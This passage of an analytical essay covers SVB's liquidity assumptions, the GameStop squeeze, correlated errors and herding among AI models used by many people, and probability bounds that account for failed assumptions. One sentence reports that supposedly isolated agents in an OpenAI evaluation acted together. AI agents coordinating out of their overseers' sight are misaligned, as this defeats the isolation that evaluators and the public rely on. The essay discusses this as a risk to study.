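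In November 2021, supervisors criticized SVB's internal liquidity model for basing deposit assumptions on banks that were not comparable. A later version assumed that a material part of the outflows would come after the first 30 days, but still showed a 30-day shortfall of roughly $18 billion in August 2022. In October, management changed two other assumptions, which lowered the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. In the guaranteed safe AI framework's terms, the bank came closer to meeting its specification by changing the world model.

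### Social media, losses and uninsured deposits

Tweets that mentioned SVB's stock ticker rose sharply at around 9 a.m. Eastern time on March 9, about two and a half hours before tweets that used the bank's name, according to Cookson and Schiller (2023). Investors were apparently discussing the bank before the wider public was. This order does not show that the tweets caused withdrawals, so Cookson, Schiller and three colleagues compared SVB with other banks.

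*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that banks with high exposure to Twitter before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. A June 2023 draft put the difference at 6.6 points for the most exposed third of banks, so the size of the effect depends on how it is measured. Heavy attention on Twitter predicted further losses hour by hour, especially at banks that already had the usual risk factors for a run. Attention amplified these risks, particularly when people retweeted widely, but negative sentiment did not. This fits Diamond's point about the newspaper story, because depositors who see a widely shared tweet know that others have seen it too.

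Stock prices are only a proxy for withdrawals, though. Combined with the usual risk factors, exposure to Twitter also predicted larger deposit outflows, but those data cover a whole quarter. Banks that people tweet about may also have customers who are quick to move money for other reasons.

The main counterargument is that losses and uninsured deposits explain most of the run. SVB had unrealized losses of more than $17 billion on its bonds and only $13.7 billion of core regulatory capital, so an uninsured depositor had good reason to withdraw even without seeing any tweets about the bank. Erica Jiang and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 10 percent of American banks had larger unrecognized losses than SVB relative to their size, but only about 1 percent relied more heavily on uninsured deposits.

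These weaknesses explain why SVB was vulnerable, but they explain less well why the run came on March 9. Its losses had been in its public accounts for months, yet on March 1 only one of 24 stock analysts advised selling. The March 8 announcement revealed little about the bonds, but it gave depositors a reason to expect others to leave. Social media probably made runs on weak banks faster and larger, but there is little evidence that it can bring down a bank whose depositors have nothing to fear.

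### Liquidity rules after 2023

The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the standard-setting Basel Committee, acknowledges that outflows in 2023 "far exceeded the levels assumed under the LCR". It adds that Credit Suisse, which also failed that March, had used a significant part of its liquid assets for operational needs and intraday payments, so they were unavailable to meet withdrawals.

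Risk.net's *Basel Committee reviewing design of liquidity ratios* reported in 2024 that the committee's review might change some assumptions or nothing. In October 2024 the committee published updated estimates of how fast distressed banks had lost deposits, and an assessment of risks that the liquidity coverage ratio does not explicitly cover. As of late 2026, the committee does not appear to have adopted new outflow rates.

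American officials also suggested changes. In 2024 Michael Hsu, the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, proposed measuring banks' liquidity over five days. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed was considering requiring larger banks to keep reserves and pledged collateral at the discount window in proportion to their uninsured deposits. Neither idea had become a rule when the two men left those posts in early 2025.

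Raising the assumed outflow for uninsured deposits to 100 percent would come close to a worst-case bound. SVB would then have needed about $163 billion in liquid assets for those deposits alone, and could have made few loans. Barr's idea would require fewer liquid assets, because a bank can also pledge loans to the central bank.

### Deposit insurance and central-bank lending

Regulators can also remove the reason to follow others. If the government in Diamond's example guarantees $1.28 after one year and $1.81 after two, a patient depositor does better by waiting, regardless of what she expects the others to do. Only the 25 depositors who need cash withdraw, and their needs don't depend on each other's actions. The guarantee costs nothing because no run happens. A private insurer would have to hold liquid reserves to make the promise credible, but a government can rely on its power to tax.

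The low outflow rates assumed for insured deposits therefore result partly from the insurance and not only from how households behave. Britain had only partial insurance in September 2007, when customers of the mortgage lender Northern Rock lined up outside its branches. The lines disappeared soon after the government guaranteed deposits at the bank.

The bank in the example could achieve the same by refusing to pay more than 25 people in the first year. Patient depositors would know that their $1.81 was safe, so no run would start. But if 40 people needed cash, 15 of them would go without. Insurance would pay all 40, but the bank would then have only $97.60 for the 60 who waited, and the government would have to add $11.20 to pay them what they were promised. Insurance thus protects against contagion but not against a common shock to depositors' needs, such as the one that led SVB's start-ups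 to draw down their accounts in 2022.

Central-bank lending lets a bank pay depositors without selling its assets at a loss. If all 100 depositors demand $1.28 each, the bank can borrow $128 against projects that will pay $200 a year later. But depositors have to believe in advance that the central bank will lend. Diamond notes that such lending is discretionary, while a deposit insurance law commits the government. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve's failure to lend for much of the Great Depression's severity.

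On March 12, 2023, American authorities used both tools. They guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed that day, and the Federal Reserve offered banks loans against the face value of their bonds, even though the bonds' market prices had fallen. First Republic, another bank with many uninsured deposits, still failed on May 1. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation attributes the failures of Signature and First Republic to contagion from SVB.

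Such protection creates moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when somebody else bears the losses. Chicago Booth explains that an insured bank may take excessive risks because it knows a risky investment won't start a run. Suppose a bank owes insured depositors $102 next year. A safe investment would pay $106, leaving $4 for the owners. A gamble would pay either $130 or $70 with equal probability, so the owners would get $28 or nothing, an average of $14. The owners prefer the gamble, although it pays $6 less on average, because the insurer covers the $32 shortfall if the gamble fails. American savings and loan associations took many such gambles in the 1980s, and their failures cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

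Leaving deposits uninsured gives customers a reason to watch the bank, but SVB's customers did little to restrain it while it built up risks, and then nearly all tried to leave within two days. Rescuing them may also have given others less reason to watch their banks. The FDIC initially estimated that SVB's failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, and it charged other banks to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors.

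In May 2023 the FDIC favored much higher insurance limits for business payment accounts, arguing that companies cannot easily spread payroll money over many banks. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 would raise the limit for many such accounts from $250,000 to $10 million. The higher limit would make business withdrawals more independent of each other, but supervisors would have to do more of the monitoring that uninsured depositors are supposed to do.

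## Coordinated buying in the GameStop short squeeze

People who coordinate deliberately want the extreme outcome, whereas most people who join a bank run would rather there were no run. They may also choose a target because a published figure shows where a system is weak. In January 2021, Reddit users urged one another to buy shares in GameStop, a struggling chain of video game stores, partly because public data showed how heavily other investors had bet against it.

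### Short selling, hedging and margin

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. If she sells at $20 and the price falls to $5, she makes $15. If the price rises to $100, she loses $80, and nothing limits how much further it can rise. Her broker demands more collateral as her losses grow, so she may eventually have to cover, which means buying the share back. In a short squeeze, a rising price forces short sellers to cover, and their purchases raise the price further.

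Exchanges publish each stock's short interest, the number of shares sold short, twice a month. At the end of 2020, GameStop's short interest was 109 percent of its shares, according to Nordot. Short interest can exceed 100 percent because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again.

A gamma squeeze works through call options. A call is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and dealers who sell calls usually hold some shares as a hedge. Suppose a dealer has sold calls on 100,000 shares, and each call gains 20 cents when the share gains a dollar. The dealer needs 20,000 shares to hedge. If the share price rises until each call gains 70 cents per dollar, the dealer needs 70,000 shares and has to buy 50,000 more, which may push the price up again.

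Coordinated buying also puts pressure on brokers. In 2021, American stock trades took two business days to settle, and a clearinghouse, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), guaranteed them during that time in case a broker failed. Bodson (2021), who ran the clearinghouse's parent company, DTCC, explains in *Written Testimony of Michael C. Bodson* that each broker has to deposit margin, most of it a Value-at-Risk charge on its unsettled trades. If a broker's customers have bought $1 billion more of a stock than they have sold, and the broker fails while the price halves, the clearinghouse loses $500 million. Margin therefore rises with volatility and with how one-sided the customers' orders are.

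A broker whose main margin requirement M exceeds its spare capital K also owes a capital premium charge. Under the rules of 2021, this was

(M − K) × M/K.

A broker with $500 million in spare capital owes a charge of $120 million if its requirement is $600 million, and about $2.5 billion if its requirement is $1.4 billion.

### The sequence in January 2021

GameStop's closing share price rose from $17.69 on January 8 to $39.92 on January 14, after the company announced new directors with e-commerce experience, S&P Global reports. The price then rose from $39 to $347 in a week, according to Newsweek. It peaked at $483 on January 28 and had fallen more than 86 percent by the end of the first week of February, Fortune (2021) reports. The number of accounts trading the stock each day grew from fewer than 10,000 at the start of January to almost 900,000 by January 27, according to Above the Law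 (2021).

Many of the new buyers used Robinhood, a commission-free broker. IR Magazine reports that Robinhood's margin requirement was $125 million on the morning of January 25. Three days later the clearinghouse demanded about $3.7 billion, including a capital premium charge of more than $2.2 billion. Robinhood had about $700 million available, according to Quartz, and its chief legal officer told DTCC before the market opened that it could not pay.

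Shortly after 9 a.m. the clearinghouse waived the capital premium charge for every broker, which cut Robinhood's bill to $1.4 billion, but the firm was still $700 million short. Robinhood let customers sell GameStop that day but not buy it, because new purchases needed margin. Its chief executive, Tenev (2021), told Congress that the firm needed the limits to keep meeting its deposit requirements and had since raised $3.4 billion. The House Financial Services Committee found that Robinhood would have defaulted without the waiver. GameStop closed at $193.60 that day, down 44 percent.

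### How much short sellers and dealers bought

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, concluded that positive sentiment sustained the rise in GameStop's price. Their *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021* (2021) found that covering, in which short sellers buy shares to close their positions, contributed to the rise at times. But covering was "a small fraction of overall buy volume", as quoted in Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by 'investor sentiment'*, and the price stayed high after its direct effects should have faded. The report gives covering a smaller role than the popular account does, in which small investors trapped the hedge funds and the funds' forced buying drove the price up.

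A rough calculation supports them on volume. GameStop had no more than about 70 million shares, so short sellers owed at most about 76 million. Investors traded an average of 100 million shares a day over the 12 trading days from January 13 to 29, or 1.2 billion in all. Even if every short seller had covered in that period, their purchases would have been only about 6 percent of the total, though some may have covered and sold short again. But volume is a poor measure of influence on the price. A day trader who buys and sells within the hour adds to volume with little net effect on the price, while a fund that has to cover buys at whatever price is available.

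In *An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Joshua Mitts of Columbia Law School and five colleagues also criticize the staff's method. The staff inferred who was short from trades made after December 24, when their data began. A fund that sold a million shares short in November and bought back 100,000 in early January would therefore look like the owner of 100,000 shares, and none of its later purchases would count as covering. This seems a serious flaw, because large short positions dated from before the data began. Another objection, that the staff counted only the more heavily short half of accounts, matters less, since that half presumably held most of the short position.

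The staff found no evidence of a gamma squeeze, partly because investors had mostly increased their buying of puts, options to sell at a fixed price. Mitts and colleagues reply that dealers who sell puts hedge by selling shares short, and buy those shares back when the price rises. That is correct, but these dealers buy back only what they sold earlier, so hedging puts can steepen a rise without adding net buying over the whole period. Mitts and colleagues estimate that hedging made up a large volume of trading, but concede that they cannot measure either squeeze without the SEC's private data.

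Catheline (2022) takes a position between these two, concluding that a short squeeze did occur but was small compared with total trading, and that most of the rise came from people who bought because they expected a squeeze. Their expectation would then have been self-fulfilling, as in a bank run. The later price also suggests that forced buying was not the main cause, since the shares were still worth roughly ten times their January starting price after seven months, long after most short sellers had covered.

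### Committed users on WallStreetBets

The Reddit forum WallStreetBets had discussed GameStop since 2019. On October 27, 2020, a user posted a video explaining how others could use the hedge fund Melvin Capital's short position to trigger a squeeze. Melvin lost 53 percent in January 2021.

In *From Reddit to Wall Street*, Lucchini, Aiello and colleagues (2021) studied how such a plan became collective action. They examined about 130,000 posts on GameStop from late November 2020 to early February 2021, with 2.6 million comments, and counted users as committed if they posted proof that they had money at stake. The forum has labels for large bets, gains and losses, and moderators approve a labeled post only if it includes a screenshot. The researchers used an image classifier to find similar screenshots in unlabeled posts. In a test, 85 percent of the images it selected were real proof, and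 it found 73 percent of all the real proof images. The labels and the classifier together identified 36,128 posts with proof, by 30,133 users.

Before the new directors arrived, users posted a few dozen proofs a day. Lucchini and colleagues found that the number rose tenfold on January 14, the day of the first price jump, and kept growing for 11 days although the price did not. General forum activity did follow the price. Users who committed early were at the center of the discussion network, where they exchanged replies with many other well-connected users. Users at the edge began to post proofs in large numbers only after January 19. As commitment grew, people wrote "we" instead of "I" more often. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of group identity and probably not the cause of the action.

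This is fairly good evidence that a core group formed before the crowd, but weaker evidence that the group caused the price rise. The tenfold increase came on the same day as the first price jump, so it did not predict that jump. The 11-day figure is also too high, because Lucchini and colleagues used opening prices. GameStop rose about 51 percent during trading on January 22, but that rise appears in their series only at the next opening, on January 25.

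*Self-induced consensus of Reddit users to characterise the GameStop short squeeze* (2021) also found signs of growing consensus well before January. In *The dynamics of the Reddit collective action* (2024), Desiderio, Aiello and colleagues found that increases in discussion preceded high trading volume, and that the total investment users reported closely followed GameStop's market value. They take the second finding as evidence of a shared strategy. But if they valued those holdings at current prices, part of the match is automatic, because the same shares are worth more when the price is higher.

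### Coordination, imitation and large investors

The case for coordination rests on the October video, the early proofs of commitment and a norm of holding through losses, which users called "diamond hands". The norm mattered because each participant does best by selling near the top while the others hold. A screenshot of a large position gave readers some reason to believe its owner was serious.

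Most of the people who took part were probably imitating others. The 30,133 users who posted proof over ten weeks equal about 3 percent of the number of accounts that traded on January 27 alone. Some of the others may have followed the plan without posting, but the main surge in posts, new subscribers and tweets came after the price had risen. As in Granovetter's riot, a few people willing to go first may have been enough to bring in many others.

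Large investors may have been as important as either group in dollar terms. The SEC staff found that institutions, including hedge funds, also bought the stock. One hedge fund, Senvest Management, reportedly made about $700 million. Nobody has divided the buying among the three groups, and trading records alone would not be enough to do so, because they don't show why someone bought. The staff wrote, in a passage that Vice quotes, that the motivation behind the buying "cannot be determined".

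### Do small investors' trades cancel out?

Suppose a million customers of one broker each trade $1,000 of a stock. If each is equally likely to buy or sell, independently of the others, the difference between purchases and sales is typically about $1 million. If three quarters of them buy, the difference is $500 million. A clearinghouse nets purchases against sales, so the broker must post far more margin in the second case, although its customers traded the same total amount.

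Financial economists had long used a similar argument to explain why uninformed investors need not distort prices. If their errors are random, their trades cancel out, and if not, better-informed traders will profit by taking the other side. Two later findings about individual investors seemed reassuring, but neither shows that their trades are independent. Ron Kaniel, Gideon Saar and Sheridan Titman found in 2008 that individual investors on the New York Stock Exchange tended to buy after prices fell and sell after they rose, which should steady prices but also means that they were acting alike. In 2020 Ivo Welch found that Robinhood customers' combined portfolio had not performed badly.

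The direct tests found that individual investors did not trade independently. Alok Kumar and Charles Lee analyzed more than 1.85 million trades by American households from 1991 to 1996, and reported in 2006 that individuals' trades were correlated. Brad Barber, Terrance Odean and Ning Zhu found the same in 2009 with records from two brokers, covering more than 700,000 investors. They divided the investors into random groups and checked whether one group's buying matched the other's. Comparing groups can reveal correlations too weak to notice between individuals. With 10,000 people in each group and a correlation of 0.0001 between any two people, the correlation between the groups' averages is 0.5.

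In 2020 Barber, Odean and two colleagues reported that Robinhood customers concentrated their buying in a few stocks more than other small investors did. So by 2021 the academic evidence was clearly against the idea that small investors' trades cancel out. A weaker assumption was still plausible, that these investors were too small a part of the market to overwhelm the professionals on the other side. In GameStop many of those professionals were short, so the rising price forced some of them to buy as well.

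Brokers were also inadequately prepared. The House Financial Services Committee found that Robinhood had used incomplete models of its margin obligations. According to Bodson, the extra risk was spread fairly evenly among brokers during the market turmoil of March 2020, but in January 2021 it was concentrated at brokers serving individual investors.

### Later meme stocks

Investors now call stocks that become popular this way meme stocks. In May 2024 Keith Gill, the best-known GameStop investor on WallStreetBets, posted for the first time in about three years. He shared a drawing of a man leaning forward in his chair and did not ask anybody to buy. GameStop's stock rose 74 percent in a day, and S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Does Roaring Kitty know something you don't?* reports that some short sellers began to cover. In July 2025, when short sellers had borrowed about half of the tradable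 shares of Kohl's, a department store chain, the stock more than doubled at the opening and closed 38 percent higher.

In a similar rally, shares of the burger chain Wendy's rose 27 percent in early trading on June 24, 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wendy's jumps over 27% as retail traders spark meme-like rally* (2026). AzerNEWS's *Reddit traders fuel Wendy's stock rally as meme stock frenzy returns* (2026) reports that short interest had grown by about 81 percent between January and the end of May, and that a widely shared post urged people to save the company. But Wendy's also had a new finance chief and a large shareholder who was considering a sale of the company, so the Reddit posts may explain only part of the rise.

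Investors now expect such episodes and publish lists of candidates, but they cannot say which stock will be next. In May 2026, WTOP News' *9 Short Squeeze Stocks That Could Take Off* (2026) listed nine companies with short interest between 6.5 and 63.6 percent of freely traded shares. Wendy's was not among them, although its short interest of 29 percent, reported in Ehsan's *Reddit Wants to 'Save Wendy's'* (2026), was higher than that of five companies on the list.

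### Settlement, disclosure and margin since 2021

In May 2024, American markets shortened settlement from two business days to one. Bodson had estimated in 2021 that this could reduce the Value-at-Risk charge by up to 40 percent. A reduction of that size would have lowered Robinhood's $1.4 billion to $840 million, still more than it had.

Disclosure has changed less. In October 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring large investment managers to report their short positions every month. The SEC would publish only the totals for each stock. A federal appeals court sent the rule back for further economic analysis in August 2025, and the SEC then postponed the first reports to 2028. The reports would help supervisors find crowded short positions, but the published totals would also help anyone looking for another stock to squeeze.

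The capital premium charge was a weak deterrent. The clearinghouse had waived it for eight firms between January 2019 and February 2021, according to MLex's *US stock clearinghouse's broader failures exposed by GameStop volatility probe*, so brokers had reason to expect a waiver. In 2022 the clearinghouse proposed capping the multiplier M/K at 2 and limiting waivers to exigent circumstances. For the broker with $500 million in spare capital, the cap would reduce the largest charge in the earlier example from $2.5 billion to $1.8 billion. The House Financial Services Committee found that most of the firms it spoke to had no explicit plans to change how they would meet margin demands in extreme volatility.

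### Past frequencies and the limits that held

The Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that Goldman Sachs analysts reportedly said the market had not seen short squeezes of this size in 25 years. If those years were a random sample, the absence of such a squeeze would put its daily probability below about 1 in 2,100, at 95 percent confidence. But few small investors were trying to cause a squeeze during those years, so the record is weak evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. Others also learn the method from a successful attempt.

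It would have been more useful to ask what a squeeze would cost. At the closing price on January 8, 2021, all of GameStop's shares were worth about $1.2 billion. The accounts that traded on January 27 could have bought the whole company at that price for less than $1,400 each. Their buying would have raised the price long before they owned every share, but the calculation shows that they could afford a squeeze. Anyone could have calculated the company's value from public figures in 2020.

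Several limits worked without anyone having to predict the buyers' behavior. Exchanges halted trading when the price moved too fast, though this only delayed orders. The clearinghouse completed its trades, and every broker met its reduced margin requirement on time. This depended partly on the waiver and on brokers refusing their own customers' orders. Companies can also respond to a squeeze by selling new shares, which gives short sellers more stock to buy. GameStop did this in May and June 2024, selling 120 million new shares for about $3 billion.

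## Correlation from many people using the same AI systems

The GameStop buyers had to persuade each other, but people who ask the same AI model for advice can act together without knowing the others exist. If a million savers ask one chatbot whether to sell after a bad week in the markets, their decisions may no longer be independent, because the chatbot's answers all come from the same training and much the same news. Drivers who follow the same navigation app already have this problem on a smaller scale.

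The strength of the effect depends on how many people follow AI advice, how few systems they use and how similar the advice is. Researchers have mostly measured the similarity of the advice.

### Algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose 100 lenders value the same house, each with a typical error of 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the average of the 100 valuations is typically off by only 1 percent. If they all switch to one model with a typical error of 5 percent, each lender becomes twice as accurate, but the average is typically off by 5 percent because they all make the same error and averaging no longer cancels it.

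Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even under normal conditions. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing the applicant it ranks highest among those still available.

| Method | Ranks her first | Ranks her second | Ranks her last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own assessment | 60% | 20% | 20% |
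| The shared algorithm | 65% | 20% | 15% |

If both firms use their own assessments, the first to choose misses her 40 percent of the time. When that happens, the second prefers the other remaining applicant 30 percent of the time, so both miss her 12 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, they miss her whenever it ranks her last, which is 15 percent of the time. Yet neither firm has a reason to go back to its own assessment, because against a competitor that uses the algorithm, a firm hires her 42.5 percent of the time with the algorithm and 42.25 percent without it.

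The loss here is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But that limit applies to average decision quality, while a safety guarantee has to cover bad outcomes that happen together.

### How often models make the same mistake

Using different models would help if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) with two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models on about 14,000 questions and the other from 349 models on about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the first set and 42 percent in the second. Random guessing among the wrong options would give matching answers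 33 and 13 percent of the time.

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the tests may explain part of this, because good models all give the same "wrong" answer when the answer key is wrong. People also pick the same tempting wrong answers, and the study has no human comparison for these questions.

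Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would get no interview, and if they all used one model, 75 percent would get none. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case independent recruiters would have rejected many of them too.

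A newer test suggests the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. A majority vote of 15 independent models, each right only 75 percent of the time, would be right about 98 percent of the time.

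*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, any number of forecasters is worth at most 1.3 independent ones, compared with five at 0.2. The human range comes from earlier research, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the questions.

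### Similar answers to open-ended questions

People also ask AI models questions that have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 such questions, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared these lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

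Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same question will look alike on this scale. When they selected pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8, the threshold for convergence. The answers in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5 percent of 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river.

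Neither study collected answers from people. Kim and colleagues cite one that did, by Wenger and Kenett (2025), which found that language models' answers on creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. This is fairly good evidence that the models' answers are homogeneous, but similar answers on creative tasks are weak evidence about whether users will sell the same stock on the same day.

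### Do AI traders herd?

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a herding experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals, but replaced the professionals with agents that ran on four language models. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time.

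The agents traded on their own signal in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. The agents made the same trade regardless of their signal in 9 percent of decisions, always against the crowd, compared with 19 percent for the professionals. In a second version, where following others can be profitable, the agents followed their signal 97 percent of the time and the professionals 51 percent.

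This is the clearest evidence that AI could reduce herding, but the agents stayed independent partly because they mistakenly ignored useful information in the earlier trades. In the 2026 version of Hansen and Lee's results, the share of trades that disregarded the signal rose from zero to 59 percent when the researchers added guidance on maximizing profit. A bank and its competitors would probably all give their agents similar guidance. The models in the experiment are also several generations old.

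Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring private information to follow the market, and they explicitly leave monoculture aside. If 1,000 traders have independent signals that are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority will practically never be wrong. If all 1,000 instead use one model that reads the same news, they share one such signal, and there is a 30 percent chance that everybody is wrong, even though nobody is herding by Hansen and Lee's definition.

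Simulated markets give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that AI traders usually kept prices near the asset's underlying value, with fewer booms and busts than people produce, although their final portfolios were more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed underlying value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Agreement helps as long as the shared information is accurate. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), market behavior varied so much that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

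Bank runs are a harder test because they can be self-fulfilling. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) put agents into simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding campaigns. Coordination failures occurred across model families, although nobody told the agents to destabilize anything. This is compatible with Hansen and Lee's result, since an agent can reason well about its own interests and still join a run.

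In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), language models played depositors in a simulation of the March 2023 bank runs. 81.3 percent of uninsured depositors and 34.5 percent of insured depositors withdrew. The rate for insured depositors is far above what liquidity rules assume for stable, insured household deposits. But the simulation is weak evidence about how depositors would behave if they delegated the decision to AI, because the models were standing in for people and their training data may have included accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse.

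### What financial authorities have observed

Financial authorities have so far mainly described risks they expect rather than events they have seen. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 warned that a common weakness in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It also said that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions. Hansen and Lee, citing a 2024 report by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), write that herding is among the most frequently mentioned risks of generative AI in capital markets.

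A year later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. In her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she added that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents would herd.

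The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reached a similar view in October 2025. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. But few of the authorities it surveyed collected data on such correlations, and fewer than half gathered any AI monitoring data every year, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

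The Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors used ChatGPT for its absence to affect trading, but it does not show that they had been trading in the same direction.

### Can shared systems be made diverse?

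A company can change an AI system that advises a million people, but nobody can directly change how a million independent investors behave. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts reliably made models' answers more varied. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders show familiar human biases that prompts can correct, and suggests that regulators could require such prompts as "cognitive guardrails". A company can also present a simulated crash to thousands of copies of its model and count how many would sell, which is impossible with human customers.

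These are real advantages, but a mistake in a guardrail that every system shares is another source of correlation. Tests on copies also leave out what the agents do once they interact. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had acted together, so independence between agents has to be tested. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that using different models does not prevent herding if the agents respond to each other.

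Using several providers may not help either if their systems follow similar rules. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models AI advisers to retail investors. In the model, spreading clients across more providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making the automated rules less synchronized did. The data centers in Virginia had a similar problem because different companies had installed controls that reacted to the same disturbance.

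An AI adviser that sells every client's shares once the market has fallen 10 percent could instead give each client a random trigger between 5 and 15 percent. About a tenth of the clients would then sell as the market's loss grew from 10 to 11 percent, rather than all of them at once. But if each sale pushes the price down to the next client's trigger, one sale can set off all the others, as in Granovetter's riot. Random triggers also give some clients a worse price than others, which may be hard to justify to them.

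### The data needed to estimate ρ

Suppose a share a of the population follows AI advice and everyone else acts independently. If all decisions are equally variable, the average correlation between two people is approximately

ρ = a²[Hρ_same + (1 − H)ρ_different].

H is the sum of the models' squared market shares, which is the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same model. The other two terms are the correlation between two people's decisions when they use the same model and the correlation when they use different models.

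Suppose 10 percent of a million people follow AI advice from three models, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, so H is 0.38. If ρ_same is 0.3 and ρ_different is 0.1, then ρ is about 0.0018, and the million people count as about 570 independent people. With ten equally popular models, they would count as about 830. More competition between providers could raise the figure further, but not above 1,000 while ρ_different stayed at 0.1.

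To estimate H, regulators would need each model's share of the money or decisions at stake. The Financial Stability Board suggests counting the institutions that use each pre-trained model. This is a start, but it gives a small broker the same weight as a large pension fund. Models with different brand names can also be very similar. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

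Measuring the two correlations requires anonymized, time-stamped records of what each system recommended and what its users then did, since people may ignore advice. Researchers could then compare random groups of each model's users, as Barber, Odean and Zhu did with brokerage customers. They would also need records of trades by people who don't use AI, because investors' trades were already correlated before chatbots existed. Outages could help separate the effect of AI advice from this existing correlation, since they remove the advice from many people at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the market.

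The records would also have to cover days of severe stress, because an automated rule to sell after a 10 percent fall adds nothing to the measured correlation until the market has fallen that far.

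## Guarantees that state and monitor their assumptions

Data from ordinary conditions cannot rule out a correlation that appears only under severe stress, so a guarantee about a population has to include the chance that its assumptions about dependence are false. Doing so usually weakens the guarantee considerably but also shows where more work would strengthen it.

### A bound in two parts

Let V be a violation of the specification, and let A mean that all the assumptions hold. Then

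P(V) = P(V | A)·P(A) + P(V | not A)·P(not A).

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this equation to correct published estimates of catastrophic risks. Because no probability exceeds 1, it implies

P(V) ≤ P(not A) + P(V | A).

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a billion a year if the assumptions hold, but the assumptions fail in one year out of 50. The overall chance of a violation is then at most about 2 percent a year. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would leave that bound at about 2 percent, but halving how often the assumptions fail would cut it to about 1 percent.

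The bound is pessimistic because some failures of the assumptions do no harm. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the probability of a catastrophe given in a report is one in a billion, but the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. For populations, the chance of a violation once the assumptions fail is often much higher than one in a thousand, because the same event can break an assumption and cause the violation, as when a bank run shows that withdrawals aren't independent and also empties the bank.

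Any argument may contain a flaw. Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument still reduces the remaining risk, much as a backup part in a machine does. But two risk models fitted to the same decades of house prices would probably fail together.

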